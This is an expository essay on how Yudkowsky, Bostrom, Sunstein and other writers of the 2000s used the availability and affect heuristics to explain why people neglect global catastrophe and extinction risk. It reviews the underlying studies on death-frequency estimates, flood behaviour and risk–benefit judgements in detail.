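# How AI risk writers of the 2000s used availability and affect to explain the neglect of global catastrophe

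## The question of neglect and the terms it needs

In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a book chapter on the mistakes people make when they judge very large dangers. Near the end he reported a question that people sometimes asked him: "If existential risk X is real, why aren't more people doing something about it?" An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and X can be any such risk, from an engineered virus to a machine intelligence that escapes control. Yudkowsky looked for answers mostly in the heuristics-and-biases programme, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s. This research tradition studies mental shortcuts through the systematic errors they cause.

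Yudkowsky lists about ten possible answers. He uses availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, to suggest that people underrate extinction because nobody remembers one. He uses affect, the habit of judging a thing by an overall good or bad feeling about it, to suggest that people who hear of a technology's benefits come to think less of its risks. He also uses affect to explain why a hundred million deaths hardly move people more than ten million do. His list also includes overconfidence and films in which somebody saves the world at the end. When he takes the question literally, as a question about *doing* something, he turns to bystander apathy, in which people look around to see whether anyone else is reacting and don't act because everyone else looks calm.

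Someone who asks why global catastrophe is neglected may want an explanation, or may mean that a real danger would have more people working on it, so this one is probably not real. A psychological account of neglect weakens that objection by giving a reason why people might ignore a real danger. It cannot show that the danger is real, since people ignore imaginary dangers too. Yudkowsky warned his readers about this limit. He wrote that anyone who suspects a psychological error should first refute the factual errors that follow from it, and that anyone who wants the yearly probability of an asteroid strike has to study astronomy and the historical record.

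### Where the argument appeared

Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto, California. He wrote the chapter together with a companion chapter on artificial intelligence. Parts of it were circulating by 3 May 2006, when Richard Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, quoted a section that Yudkowsky had posted to SL4, a mailing list for futurists. On 4 June, Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, sent full drafts of both chapters to SL4 and several other lists. Many of the recipients were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to move past the limits of human biology. He asked them to point out any gross mistakes and advised them to read the psychology chapter first.

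Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied six days later in the *Two draft papers* thread (Hanson, 2006). He called the chapter on biases "excellent" and spent the rest of a long message disputing the other one. He saw no good reason to think that a single, fairly isolated AI system could suddenly go from negligible to overwhelmingly powerful. One of the first readers on record therefore accepted the psychology but, without inconsistency, remained unconvinced about the danger that most concerned its author.

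A revised draft of *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* is dated 31 August 2006. Its passage on availability is nearly identical to the one in the printed chapter. The draft's claim that "people" fail to extrapolate from small hazards to large ones, for example, became a claim about "most people" in print.

Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković 2008) in July 2008. Its editors, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, brought together 25 contributors on subjects including natural catastrophes, nuclear war, totalitarianism, nanotechnology and social collapse. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, held a conference on the same theme that month.

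In August 2007, *On Cognitive Biases and Markets*, a post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, recommended the draft of Yudkowsky's chapter as "a very useful primer", on the grounds that many people would regard an economic collapse as the end of the world anyway. The post describes Yudkowsky as a contributor to Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of reasoning and how to avoid them. He brought much of the chapter's material to that blog and later to its successor, the community site LessWrong. The readers of these two sites came to call themselves rationalists.

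### Two shortcuts and how they go wrong

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard question with an easier one. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, illustrated the idea with eyesight. People judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This usually works because distant objects look less sharp, but visibility also affects sharpness. People therefore overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when the air is very clear. These errors are biases, meaning that they have a predictable direction rather than being random.

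The availability heuristic works the same way, but with memory instead of eyesight. A person uses it when she estimates how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) give the example of a person who estimates how common divorce is in her community by recalling divorces among her acquaintances. This is sensible because common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. But ease of recall also depends on things unrelated to the local divorce rate, such as whether the last divorce was a month ago or whether the couple quarrelled in public. These raise or lower her estimate even though the true rate has not changed.

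Some events seem so unusual that no past case looks relevant. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge these events by trying to construct a story that leads to them from the present. If no reasonable story comes to mind, people think the event impossible or very unlikely. This matters for extinction, which has no remembered cases but is the subject of many stories. Tversky and Kahneman also expected many readers to have noticed that accidental nuclear war seems more probable after a film that portrays one vividly. Availability can therefore raise an estimate of catastrophe as well as lower it, so anyone who uses it as an explanation has to say what people are recalling or imagining. There is also less evidence for this account, because all ten studies in the paper had answers that someone could count, such as the number of words with K as the third letter. Tversky and Kahneman offered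 examples and what they called speculation for unique events.

Affect, in this literature, means the sense of goodness or badness attached to a thing, a word or an image. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007; first published 2002), in *The affect heuristic*, ask readers to notice how quickly a feeling arrives with the word "treasure" or the word "hate". A person uses the affect heuristic when she relies on that feeling to judge something else, such as how risky, useful or important a thing is. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, give the everyday example of mobile phones. Someone who feels good about mobile phones will rate their benefits higher and their risks lower than someone who feels less warmly about them.

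This shortcut, too, is usually useful. Consulting one feeling is much quicker than listing pros and cons, and the feeling often reflects a good deal of past experience. But risk and benefit are separate quantities. In roller skating, another of Finucane and colleagues' examples, the pleasure is separate from the chance of colliding with a car. If a single feeling supplies both ratings, good news about the pleasure improves the feeling and so lowers the rated danger, although nobody has learned anything about cars. Finucane and colleagues think that in reality risk and benefit tend, if anything, to rise together. Societies forbid most activities that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous ones that remain are mostly useful.

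### Global catastrophe and extinction

A global catastrophic risk, as Bostrom and Ćirković use the term, is one that could do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The definition is deliberately loose. The Future of Humanity Institute's online introduction to the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* gives two reference points. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage does not qualify. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion does, even if some region of the world escapes. The institute saw no need to set a threshold between the two, so the classification of events within that thousandfold range is left open.

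Existential risks are a much smaller class within global catastrophic risks. By Yudkowsky's figures, the 1918 influenza killed 25 to 50 million people and the Second World War killed 60 million. Humanity recovered from both of these global catastrophes. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers, either because nobody survives or because the survivors' descendants permanently lose the prospects they would otherwise have had. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an example of the latter.

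People often use "global catastrophe" and "extinction" interchangeably, which usually does little harm, but the difference matters for an explanation that rests on memory. Pandemics and world wars are in the history books, and in 2008 many people still remembered the Second World War. There are no examples of human extinction to remember. If people underrate a danger because they can't recall examples of it, they should underrate extinction most and a pandemic on the scale of 1918 much less. Someone who finds that people neglect both equally would have to look for a different or additional cause.

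### What neglect can mean

"Neglect" can mean at least three things: underestimating the probability of a catastrophe, caring too little about it, and doing too little about it. These often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but a person can do any one of them without the other two.

Suppose the best available estimate of the chance that an engineered pandemic kills everyone this century is one in a hundred. A nurse believes the chance is one in a million. The idea still appals her, and every month she gives what she can afford to a group that works on vaccines, reasoning that one in a million times eight billion people is 8,000 expected deaths. Her estimate is far too low, but she cares about the risk and acts on it. A laboratory technician accepts the figure of one in a hundred but feels no concern. He checks orders for synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences because a company pays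 him to, and he does it well. A teacher also accepts one in a hundred and lies awake over it, but she has never done anything about it because she assumes that governments are dealing with it.

A survey of probability estimates alone would identify only the nurse, while a count of who gives money or works on the problem would identify only the teacher. Better evidence might correct the nurse's estimate, but it would not help the teacher, whose estimate is already right.

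All three conditions appear in the 2008 chapter. Yudkowsky says that people may tend to underestimate risks of extinction, which is a claim about probability. He also says that people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer will discuss the end of humanity "with perfect calm", which is a claim about concern. The question he is sometimes asked is about action. He was at least partly aware of the difference, since he used bystander apathy only to answer that question in its literal form, but he put explanations of all three conditions in a single list.

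Each condition also needs a standard, because "too low" and "too little" are comparisons. Researchers can compare people's guesses about common causes of death with mortality statistics, but they can't do this for extinction. Tversky and Kahneman conceded that the true probability of a unique event is unknowable, but argued that someone who knows which heuristic produced an estimate may still be able to tell which way it is likely to err. A claim that availability leads people to underrate extinction has to rest on this kind of reasoning. Those who make it can argue for the direction of the error but can't measure its size, so the claim depends heavily on their being right about what comes to people's minds.

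Whether people care too little about global catastrophe is a moral question, and reasonable people disagree about how much worse the death of everyone is than the death of nearly everyone. Judging whether they do too little also involves practical questions. Inaction alone is weak evidence of bias, because a person who does nothing may have concluded, correctly, that nothing within her reach would help or that other causes deserve her time more.

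Availability most directly influences estimates of probability, while affect influences how risky a technology seems and how much people care about a harm. To explain inaction with either one, we must also assume that people who gave a higher estimate, or who felt more, would do more. This is plausible as a rule, though the teacher is an obvious exception. In 2008 there were no experiments to settle the matter for extinction. Yudkowsky wrote that he had relied on general cognitive psychology because there was not yet an experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks, and added that there should be.

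## The psychology studies that were cited, 1962 to 2002

Yudkowsky relied on studies of smaller dangers rather than experiments on extinction. Between 1962 and 2002, psychologists and geographers asked people about tornadoes, diabetes, river floods, food preservatives and shares on the stock market. These studies measured different things. Those on causes of death measured people's estimates of frequency, those on floods dealt largely with concern and precautions, and those on affect mostly used ratings of risk and benefit.

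### Estimates of causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, studied how well people can estimate how often Americans die of various causes. They thought this mattered for policy because citizens who misjudge risks will misdirect society's resources. They chose 41 causes of death from national statistics. Heart disease killed 360,000 of every 100 million residents each year, while poisoning by vitamins killed one in 200 million.

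The main experiment tested 111 people who answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon's student newspaper and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, whom the researchers regarded as among the town's best-informed citizens. Everyone saw the same 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they chose the cause more likely to kill a randomly picked American in the next year, then wrote down how many times more likely it was.

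Both groups did well above chance, with the students choosing correctly 71 per cent of the time and the league members 77 per cent. They could generally pick the right cause when it killed at least twice as many people as the other one. They were much worse at estimating how many times as many people it killed. All averages here are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very large answers. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of students and 23 per cent of league members chose stroke, and the students' average estimate was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Asthma killed 920 times as many people as botulism, but the students' average estimate was 1.5 times and the league members' about 9 times. Some estimates were too high. Motor vehicle accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, and the students'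 average estimate was 356 times.

Lichtenstein and colleagues divided these errors into a primary and a secondary bias. They plotted the judged ratio for each pair against the true ratio and fitted a line to the points. The line was too flat, which means that people underestimated large ratios. They called this general flattening the primary bias. The secondary bias is how far individual pairs fell from the line. Many were well above or below it because people misjudged those particular causes by more than the flattening would predict, or in a different direction.

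The comparison of stroke and botulism shows both biases. Strokes killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism. For a true ratio of that size, the students' line predicts a judged ratio of about 1,000, which is roughly a hundred times too small because of the primary bias. The students' actual average was 106, almost ten times smaller still. This further shortfall is the secondary bias, which comes from something particular to strokes and botulism.

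People might underestimate large ratios simply because they dislike writing large numbers. To check this, Lichtenstein and colleagues gave other students the same task with pairs of English words and pairs of occupations. The students did not underestimate large ratios for words, and did so for occupations only at around 1,000 to 1. With causes of death, the underestimation began at about 50 to 1, so discomfort with large numbers can't be the main cause.

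When people misjudge the ratio of deaths from two causes, researchers can't tell from the ratio which cause they misjudged. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore asked 74 more students to estimate the yearly deaths from each cause directly. As a starting point, they gave 40 students the true figure for motor vehicle accidents, about 50,000 deaths a year, and 34 the true figure for electrocution, about 1,000. They dropped four students whose answers were wildly high or low. The direct estimates showed the primary bias in its more familiar form, with students overestimating rare causes and underestimating common ones. The switch from overestimating to underestimating came at about 800 deaths a year in the motor vehicle group and about 250 in the electrocution group.

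| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, vehicle group | Estimate, electrocution group | Estimate divided by the fitted curve (vehicle group; electrocution group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 | 1.97; 1.96 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 | 1.82; 2.86 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 | 0.65; 0.47 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 | 2.10; 1.30 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 | 0.34; 0.22 |
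| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 91,285 | 6.77; 9.32 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 | 0.54; 0.31 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 97,701 | 0.75; 1.14 |

The last column gives the secondary bias. A value of 2 means that the students' estimate was twice what the curve predicts for a cause of that frequency. Both groups underestimated homicide, guessing fewer than half the true number of deaths. They overestimated it only relative to other causes of similar frequency. They also ranked it above diabetes, which killed about twice as many people. Someone who reads that people "overestimate homicide" could easily think the students' guesses were above the true number.

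In the direct estimates, students thought that accidents and disease killed about equally many people, although disease killed about 15 times as many. Students who judged pairs put the ratio of disease deaths to accident deaths at 1.6 to 1 on average. The league members' average was 11.6 to 1, which is not far off. The error was therefore mostly the students', possibly because people their age know more people who have died in crashes than of strokes.

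Individuals were also less accurate than the averages suggest. The median student's ratios were wrong by a factor of 22.5 and the median league member's by a factor of 17.6. The secondary biases of the two groups correlated strongly, at .90. Students and league members were wrong about the same causes in the same directions, which suggests that something they shared was misleading them.

### What newspapers printed

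To see whether newspaper coverage might help explain the biases in people's estimates, Lichtenstein and colleagues counted the deaths from each cause reported in the local paper, the *Eugene Register-Guard*, on every day of alternate months in 1975, a total of 184 days. Nineteen of the 41 causes never appeared, among them diabetes, breast cancer and tuberculosis. The newspaper reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. Across all 41 causes, the number of reported deaths correlated at only .33 with the true frequencies. It correlated at .59 and .56 with the secondary biases in the two groups that made direct estimates, higher than any other single measure the researchers tried.

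They also tested whether people overestimate events that kill many at once. Thirteen employees of the Oregon Research Institute estimated how many people die in a typical fatal episode of each cause. Laboratory studies had found that people who see a word repeated several times in a row tend to underestimate how often it appeared, which gave some reason to expect that events with many deaths would seem rarer than they are. The students instead overestimated them, and floods, tornadoes and fires were all among the ten causes they overestimated most in comparison with the curve. In this material, at least, people gave more weight to disasters than to asthma or diabetes, and did not neglect an event because it was a disaster.

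Lichtenstein and colleagues offered two explanations for the secondary bias. People may accurately remember unrepresentative information, such as a newspaper that reports ten times as many homicides as suicides. Or they may remember sensational deaths more easily than quiet ones, even when they have heard of both equally often. Only the second explanation involves a fault in memory. The 1978 experiments can't distinguish between the two, because a reader who remembered every page of the *Register-Guard* perfectly would also think homicide more common than suicide. Pachur (2024) returned to this conclusion in *The perception of dramatic risks*, subtitled "Biased media, but unbiased minds".

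The link between availability and the primary bias is looser. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that people may recall roughly similar numbers of examples for rare and common causes, which would make their estimates for the two more similar. But they also suggested anchoring, in which people start from a number and adjust it too little. Their data support anchoring, since students who started from 50,000 vehicle deaths gave higher estimates than the others for 34 of the 41 causes. The overestimation of rare causes is therefore poor evidence that people judge by remembered examples. It also can't explain why people underrate a rare disaster, because it would lead them to overrate one.

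In the last experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues tried to correct the errors. They told some students that people rely on what they can easily imagine or remember, or have seen in the news, and asked them not to let this influence them. The warning made no difference. In one version, students saw the average answers from the original experiment for 19 badly misjudged pairs and tried to improve on them. Those who had received the explanation came closer to the truth 54 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who had not. Students who knew about the bias still did not know how large it was for a particular pair, and the instructions did not give them the missing statistics.

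In a 1979 study, Barbara Combs, one of the 1978 researchers, and Paul Slovic extended the newspaper count. According to Yudkowsky, they tallied the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that errors in probability judgements correlated at .85 and .89 with selective reporting. These figures are much higher than those from Eugene, and he does not make clear which quantities they relate. An "error" could be the secondary bias or simply the difference between an estimate and the truth. "Selective reporting" could mean the number of deaths reported in the newspaper, or that number compared with the actual number of deaths. Yudkowsky also does not specify whether there is one correlation for each newspaper.

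Taking true frequency into account matters because common causes of death tend to get both more coverage and higher estimates, so the two would correlate to some extent even if newspapers misled nobody. Only a correlation that accounts for true frequency is evidence that coverage goes with *mis*judgement. The Eugene figures of .59 and .56 account for it, but .85 and .89 may not. Those two figures therefore show a strong association between newspapers and public judgement, but not how much of people's error goes with the news. No correlation would settle which influences the other, because editors presumably print more about deaths that their readers already find striking.

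### Floods and the worst that people remember

Geographers had been asking similar questions of people who lived with real hazards. Lichtenstein and colleagues summarised several of these field surveys, including work by Ian Burton, Robert Kates and Gilbert White. People misjudged the dangers of floods, earthquakes, hurricanes and drought, but were more accurate about hazards that struck often, had struck recently or affected their livelihood. These findings fit the idea that people judge by experience, which implies that they are worst at judging hazards they have never experienced.

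Kates had proposed a more specific version in 1962, in work on how people on flood plains see the danger of flooding. Yudkowsky quotes him as saying that they find it hard to conceive of floods that have never occurred, and are "very much prisoners of their experience". Kates added that recent floods appear to set "an upward bound to the size of loss" that managers think they should worry about. This perceived upper bound means that people treat the worst event they have experienced as the worst that can happen.

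Imagine a shopkeeper who has worked beside a river for 30 years. She has seen six floods, none above her ankles, and now keeps her stock on shelves at knee height. Her memory is excellent, and her estimate of how often the river floods is about right, but she wrongly concludes that the water won't reach her knees. Suppose a flood as high as her counter has a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in any year. The chance of 30 years without one is 0.995^30, or about 86 per cent. Most shopkeepers with 30 years' experience would therefore never have seen such a flood, and their experience would be a poor guide to whether one could occur.

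The newspaper studies found a different error, in which people overrate homicide because they have too many examples in mind. The shopkeeper has seen a fair sample of ordinary floods but no large one, so she has trouble judging the size of a large flood and only indirectly its frequency. Kates's remark was also about which losses people think they ought to worry about, which is closer to concern than to probability. Someone might admit that a flood could reach the shop counter and still plan only for the kind she has seen.

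Yudkowsky cites a 1978 book by Burton, Kates and White for the finding that dams and levees make floods less frequent but can raise the average damage per year. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a town floods every five years and each flood costs $1 million, an average of $200,000 a year. The town then builds a levee that stops all the ordinary floods, and people build houses and factories on the land it protects. Once in 50 years, the river comes over the top and does $20 million of damage. The average is now $400,000 a year, although a typical resident sees far fewer floods than residents did before the levee.

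Yudkowsky's explanation is that the dams "apparently create a false sense of security", so people take fewer precautions. The perceived upper bound would have this effect, since small floods no longer remind anyone of the river. But higher damage does not by itself prove that people made a mistake. Land behind a levee is useful, and a factory that earns enough over 50 dry years can be worth building even if a flood then destroys it. To show a false sense of security, one would need to know how likely the residents thought a flood was, and whether they would have built elsewhere had they believed otherwise.

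Yudkowsky reports that people refuse flood insurance even when subsidies bring the price far below the actuarially fair level, which is the average payout. If a house has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a flood that does $50,000 of damage, the fair annual premium is $500. A cautious owner might well pay more than that to avoid the risk, and an owner who believes the odds should gladly pay $100. Yudkowsky links the refusal to Kates's idea that people can't picture a flood worse than those they remember, but he doesn't say how many people refuse or how large the subsidies were.

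There are other reasons for turning down a good deal. An owner may expect the government to help after a disaster, doubt that the insurer will pay, not have $100 to spare, or never have heard of the subsidy. Her estimate of the probability could be accurate in each of these cases. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) later drew on experiments on insurance decisions to study what determines whether people protect themselves against severe losses from a rare hazard. Unbought insurance shows that people did too little by the standard of a fair premium, but further evidence is needed to show that this was because they remembered only small floods.

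### Why people rate useful things as safe

Research on affect began with a puzzling pattern in how people rated hazards. In a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff and others, and in several later studies, people tended to rate a hazard as less risky the more beneficial they thought it was. They rated vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and smoking, alcoholic drinks and food additives as the reverse. Researchers call this pattern the inverse relation. It was puzzling because risk and benefit probably tend to rise together in reality.

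In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was linked to how people felt about an activity in general. Those who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and those who disliked it did the opposite. This suggested that people consult their feelings about an activity when they judge both its risks and its benefits.

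Finucane and colleagues, who included both Alhakami and Slovic, saw another possible explanation. A person asked to rate the risk of X-rays might think about their risks, subtract their benefits and report the difference. If she does the reverse when asked about benefits, her two ratings will be inversely related even though she has only calculated. Alhakami and Slovic's data could not rule this out, so the 2000 paper describes two experiments designed to distinguish feeling from calculation.

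One study used time pressure. If the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit comes from feeling, which is quicker than calculation, then hurrying people should strengthen it. In the study, 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and surfing, for their risk to Australian society and separately for their benefit, each on a seven-point scale. For 28 of the students, a clock on the screen ran out after 5.2 seconds, and the computer then beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

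Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings in several ways. Across the average ratings of the 23 items, it was nearly the same with time pressure (−.80) as without it (−.75). Both figures were partly due to the two most extreme items, cigarettes and solar power. When the researchers left these out and calculated a correlation for each student separately, the average was −.45 under time pressure and −.33 without it. That difference was borderline significant, and only on the more lenient one-tailed test.

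The remaining calculation comes closest to the idea of an affect heuristic. It measures whether the students who thought a single item, such as alcoholic drinks, more beneficial also thought it less risky. This correlation averaged −.12 without time pressure and −.37 with it, and was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. Time pressure lowered it from .07 to −.71 for alcoholic drinks and from −.07 to −.30 for nuclear power. The difference was statistically significant for five items, which did not include nuclear power.

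When Slovic and colleagues summarised this experiment two years later, they wrote that the inverse relation "increased greatly". That description fits the item-by-item figures but somewhat overstates the others. The time pressure was also mild. The hurried students took 101 seconds over all their risk ratings and the unhurried ones 127, a difference of about one second per item. Perhaps the most interesting result is the correlation of −.12 among the unhurried students, which means that how beneficial a student thought an item was predicted very little about how risky she thought it. Finucane and colleagues noticed that these correlations were weaker than Alhakami and Slovic's. They suggested that the earlier participants, who were working through a long set of tasks, may have felt hurried even without a time limit, and that Australians and Americans may see some hazards differently.

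Their other experiment tried to change the feeling directly. University of Oregon students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each and rated it again. The researchers divided them into four groups, whose texts argued that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high or that the benefits were low. Each text kept to its own subject. The one on the low risk of nuclear power described federal inspectors at every plant and a good safety record. The one on its high benefit described freedom from oil imports and an almost unlimited supply. (The description of the participants gives a total of 213 students, but the sizes of the four groups add up to 219, and the analysis uses the larger figure.)

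If one feeling supplies both ratings, and people aren't simply learning what the texts tell them, a text about risk should also change the ratings of benefit. This happened with the students who read that nuclear power was safe. Their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned benefits. Across the four kinds of text and three technologies, the rating that the text did not address moved in the predicted direction in ten cases out of twelve. The exceptions were the texts that played down the benefits of nuclear power and of food preservatives, which did not raise the ratings of risk.

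Individual students' answers were less consistent. Each of the 219 students read three texts, which gives 657 attempts to change a rating. In 331 of these, about half, the rating that the text addressed moved in the intended direction. The other rating then moved as the theory predicts in 45 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 31 per cent and moved the opposite way in 23 per cent. So both ratings changed as predicted in about 150 of the 657 attempts. The effect is there, since the other rating moved as predicted nearly twice as often as it moved the opposite way, but it is a tendency that most attempts didn't show.

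This experiment is still the stronger of the two, because the researchers changed what people read and measured how their ratings changed. It remains uncertain whether feelings caused the change. Students could have reasoned from low risk to high benefit, though Finucane and colleagues thought this would be difficult. For example, a student who reads that the government keeps inspectors at every nuclear plant might infer that the country must need the electricity. Students may also have guessed the purpose of a persuasive text and answered accordingly. The researchers asked for ratings of risk and benefit, but did not ask the students how they felt about nuclear power before or after reading.

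Slovic and other colleagues did ask about feelings in a 1999 survey of British toxicologists. The toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemical items, including benzene, aspirin and second-hand smoke, from bad to good. They then judged the risk from a very small exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to worry a regulator. Of the 97 toxicologists, 95 saw more risk in the chemicals they had rated as worse, although one would expect similar, low risk ratings for everything at such doses. The median correlation between goodness and risk was −.50, so expert knowledge did not prevent the pattern. The survey links risk judgments to feeling more directly than the student experiments do, although a toxicologist might call benzene "bad" because she knows how toxic it is.

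Ganzach found a limit to the pattern in a 2001 study of financial analysts, which Slovic and colleagues also describe. Investors normally expect riskier stocks to have higher returns, and the analysts judged familiar stocks this way. But when they thought an unfamiliar stock was good, they expected a high return *and* a low risk, and when they thought it was bad, they expected a low return and a high risk. They seem to have based both judgements on an overall impression when they had little else to go on. This gives some reason to expect the affect heuristic to matter most for new technologies, which are unfamiliar to nearly everybody, though the findings on toxicologists suggest that familiarity does not always remove it.

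### Saving 150 lives or 98 per cent of them

Affect may also influence how much people care about a harm, apart from how likely they think it is. Later writers on catastrophe cited an experiment by Slovic on airport safety, which Slovic and colleagues reported in 2002 and listed as unpublished. Participants read about a proposal to buy new safety equipment and about critics who thought the money would do more good elsewhere in airport safety. They rated their support from 0 to 20. One group read that the equipment would save 150 lives. Four others read that it would save 98, 95, 90 or 85 per cent of 150 lives.

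Average support was 10.4 for saving 150 lives and 13.6 for saving 98 per cent of them, or 147. Three-quarters of the 98 per cent group gave a rating of 13 or more, compared with 37 per cent of the 150 group. Average support fell to 12.9 for 95 per cent, and to 11.7 and 10.9 for the two lower percentages. Only the averages for 98 and 95 per cent differed from 10.4 by a statistically significant amount. Slovic and colleagues' main claim is that people support saving part of a group more than saving all of it, so it rests on the two highest percentages.

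They argue that people know saving 150 lives is good but have no clear feeling about how good, because they have nothing to compare it with. People can easily see that 98 per cent is close to the maximum, so it makes a clearer, favourable impression and counts for more. They call this proportion dominance. It depends on people seeing one proposal at a time. In related research on life-saving programmes by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, the number of lives mattered more once people could compare the programmes side by side. People who saw both airport proposals together would be unlikely to prefer saving 147 lives to saving 150.

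The result can also be read less psychologically. People who read "98 per cent of 150 lives" learned that 150 people were at risk and that the equipment rarely failed them. Those who read only "150 lives" learned neither fact, and might have imagined that thousands would die anyway. The percentage group therefore had more information, some of which was a reason for support. The experiment still establishes that the bare number left people fairly unmoved, which is what matters for the argument about large catastrophes.

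Slovic and colleagues added that feelings can also produce the opposite problem. When an outcome has a strong emotional meaning, as cancer and lottery jackpots do, people react to the thought of it and pay too little attention to its probability. They cited experiments by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people's view of an emotionally powerful prospect changed surprisingly little as its probability went from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. Slovic and colleagues thought this helped explain why public worry about nuclear power and traces of toxic chemicals does not fade when experts say the chances of harm are very small. The affect heuristic can therefore make people care too little about a large number of deaths that stirs little feeling, or too much about a very small chance of a death they dread.

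Human extinction might leave people as unmoved as a figure of 150 lives, or it might frighten them as much as cancer. The disasters in these studies were far too small to settle this, and none of the studies covered an event that would kill everyone. Floods had the highest death toll per episode of any cause on Lichtenstein and colleagues' list, and the employees who rated them put that toll at between five and six people on average. The airport equipment would save 150 lives at most.

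## How other writers on catastrophe explained neglect, 2002 to 2008

Six years before Yudkowsky's chapter appeared, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called risk perception "an active but rather messy field". He warned that even firm evidence of bias about personal risks would have to be applied carefully to human extinction. Other writers of the time attributed neglect to recent disasters, religious habits of thought, elections or the limits of insurance, and only some of them drew on the same psychology as Yudkowsky.

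### Bostrom and the good story

Bostrom's main psychological suggestion was that people have a "good-story bias". Much of what they hear about the future comes from films and novels, and if fiction shapes what seems realistic, they will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories. He asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humankind went extinct without warning and nothing replaced it. Hardly anyone makes such films because they would not be much fun to watch. Films about robot armies are common, but Bostrom thought humanity was extremely unlikely to end in a conventional war with robots about as clever as people. He advised readers to give more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

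The good-story bias is close to the availability heuristic, though Bostrom did not use that name. He attributed neglect to the lack of a good story rather than the lack of a remembered case, and the two explanations make different predictions. Nobody remembers an extinction of any kind, so memory alone gives people no reason to rate one kind as more likely than another. The good-story bias implies that people will overestimate the risk of a robot war and underestimate the risk of a virus that kills everyone before a hero can act. Bostrom suggested that correcting for the bias would "possibly" also raise the estimate of total existential risk, but he had no experiment to support the idea.

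His references include neither the 1978 study of causes of death nor the experiments on risk and benefit. He called the evidence as a whole "ambiguous". He reported a widespread belief that the public overestimates highly publicised dangers such as plane crashes and murders, and a 1999 poll in which people overestimated many common risks to their own health. He contrasted these with a 2001 study by Benjamin and others, who found the data consistent with people estimating risks rationally, apart from a slight distortion because exact figures take effort to keep in mind.

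In a note, he wondered whether the earlier research had taught the public to do better, so that each bias disappeared once people agreed that it existed. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned their students about the bias and the students did no better, which is evidence against this.

Bostrom also gave reasons for neglect that had little to do with judging odds. He was surprised by how little systematic work there was on existential risks, and complained that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly. He attributed this partly to the novelty of the technologies involved, partly to the subject being speculative and crossing many disciplines, and partly to people's dislike of thinking seriously about something depressing. These are mostly reasons why researchers in particular stay away.

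Bostrom noted that people learned to manage floods, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, which cannot work for a disaster that leaves no survivors. He thought people might find extinction hard to take seriously "simply because we have never yet witnessed such disasters". Yudkowsky would later make nearly the same argument, but Bostrom gave it only one sentence and cited no psychology.

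Bostrom also suggested that people who reduce existential risk get little of the warm feeling that comes from helping a visible victim, because a risk that has not yet materialised causes no suffering to anyone alive. He therefore wanted society to give more credit to those who work on global safety. If he was right, a donor could accept his estimate of at least a 25 per cent chance of existential disaster and still give her money to a famine appeal.

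### Sunstein on panic and indifference

Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, used much the same psychology as Yudkowsky but drew a less one-sided conclusion. He thought availability makes people too afraid of what has recently happened and too relaxed about what has not. *The Laws of Fear*, his 2002 review of a collection of Slovic's papers, also discussed how people misjudge causes of death and tend to think risky things useless.

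Disaster insurance was one of his regular examples. People buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, and sales decline as the memory fades. People on flood plains are much less likely to have flood insurance if there has been no recent flood. A homeowner can therefore worry too much one year and too little ten years later, even if the hazard hasn't changed.

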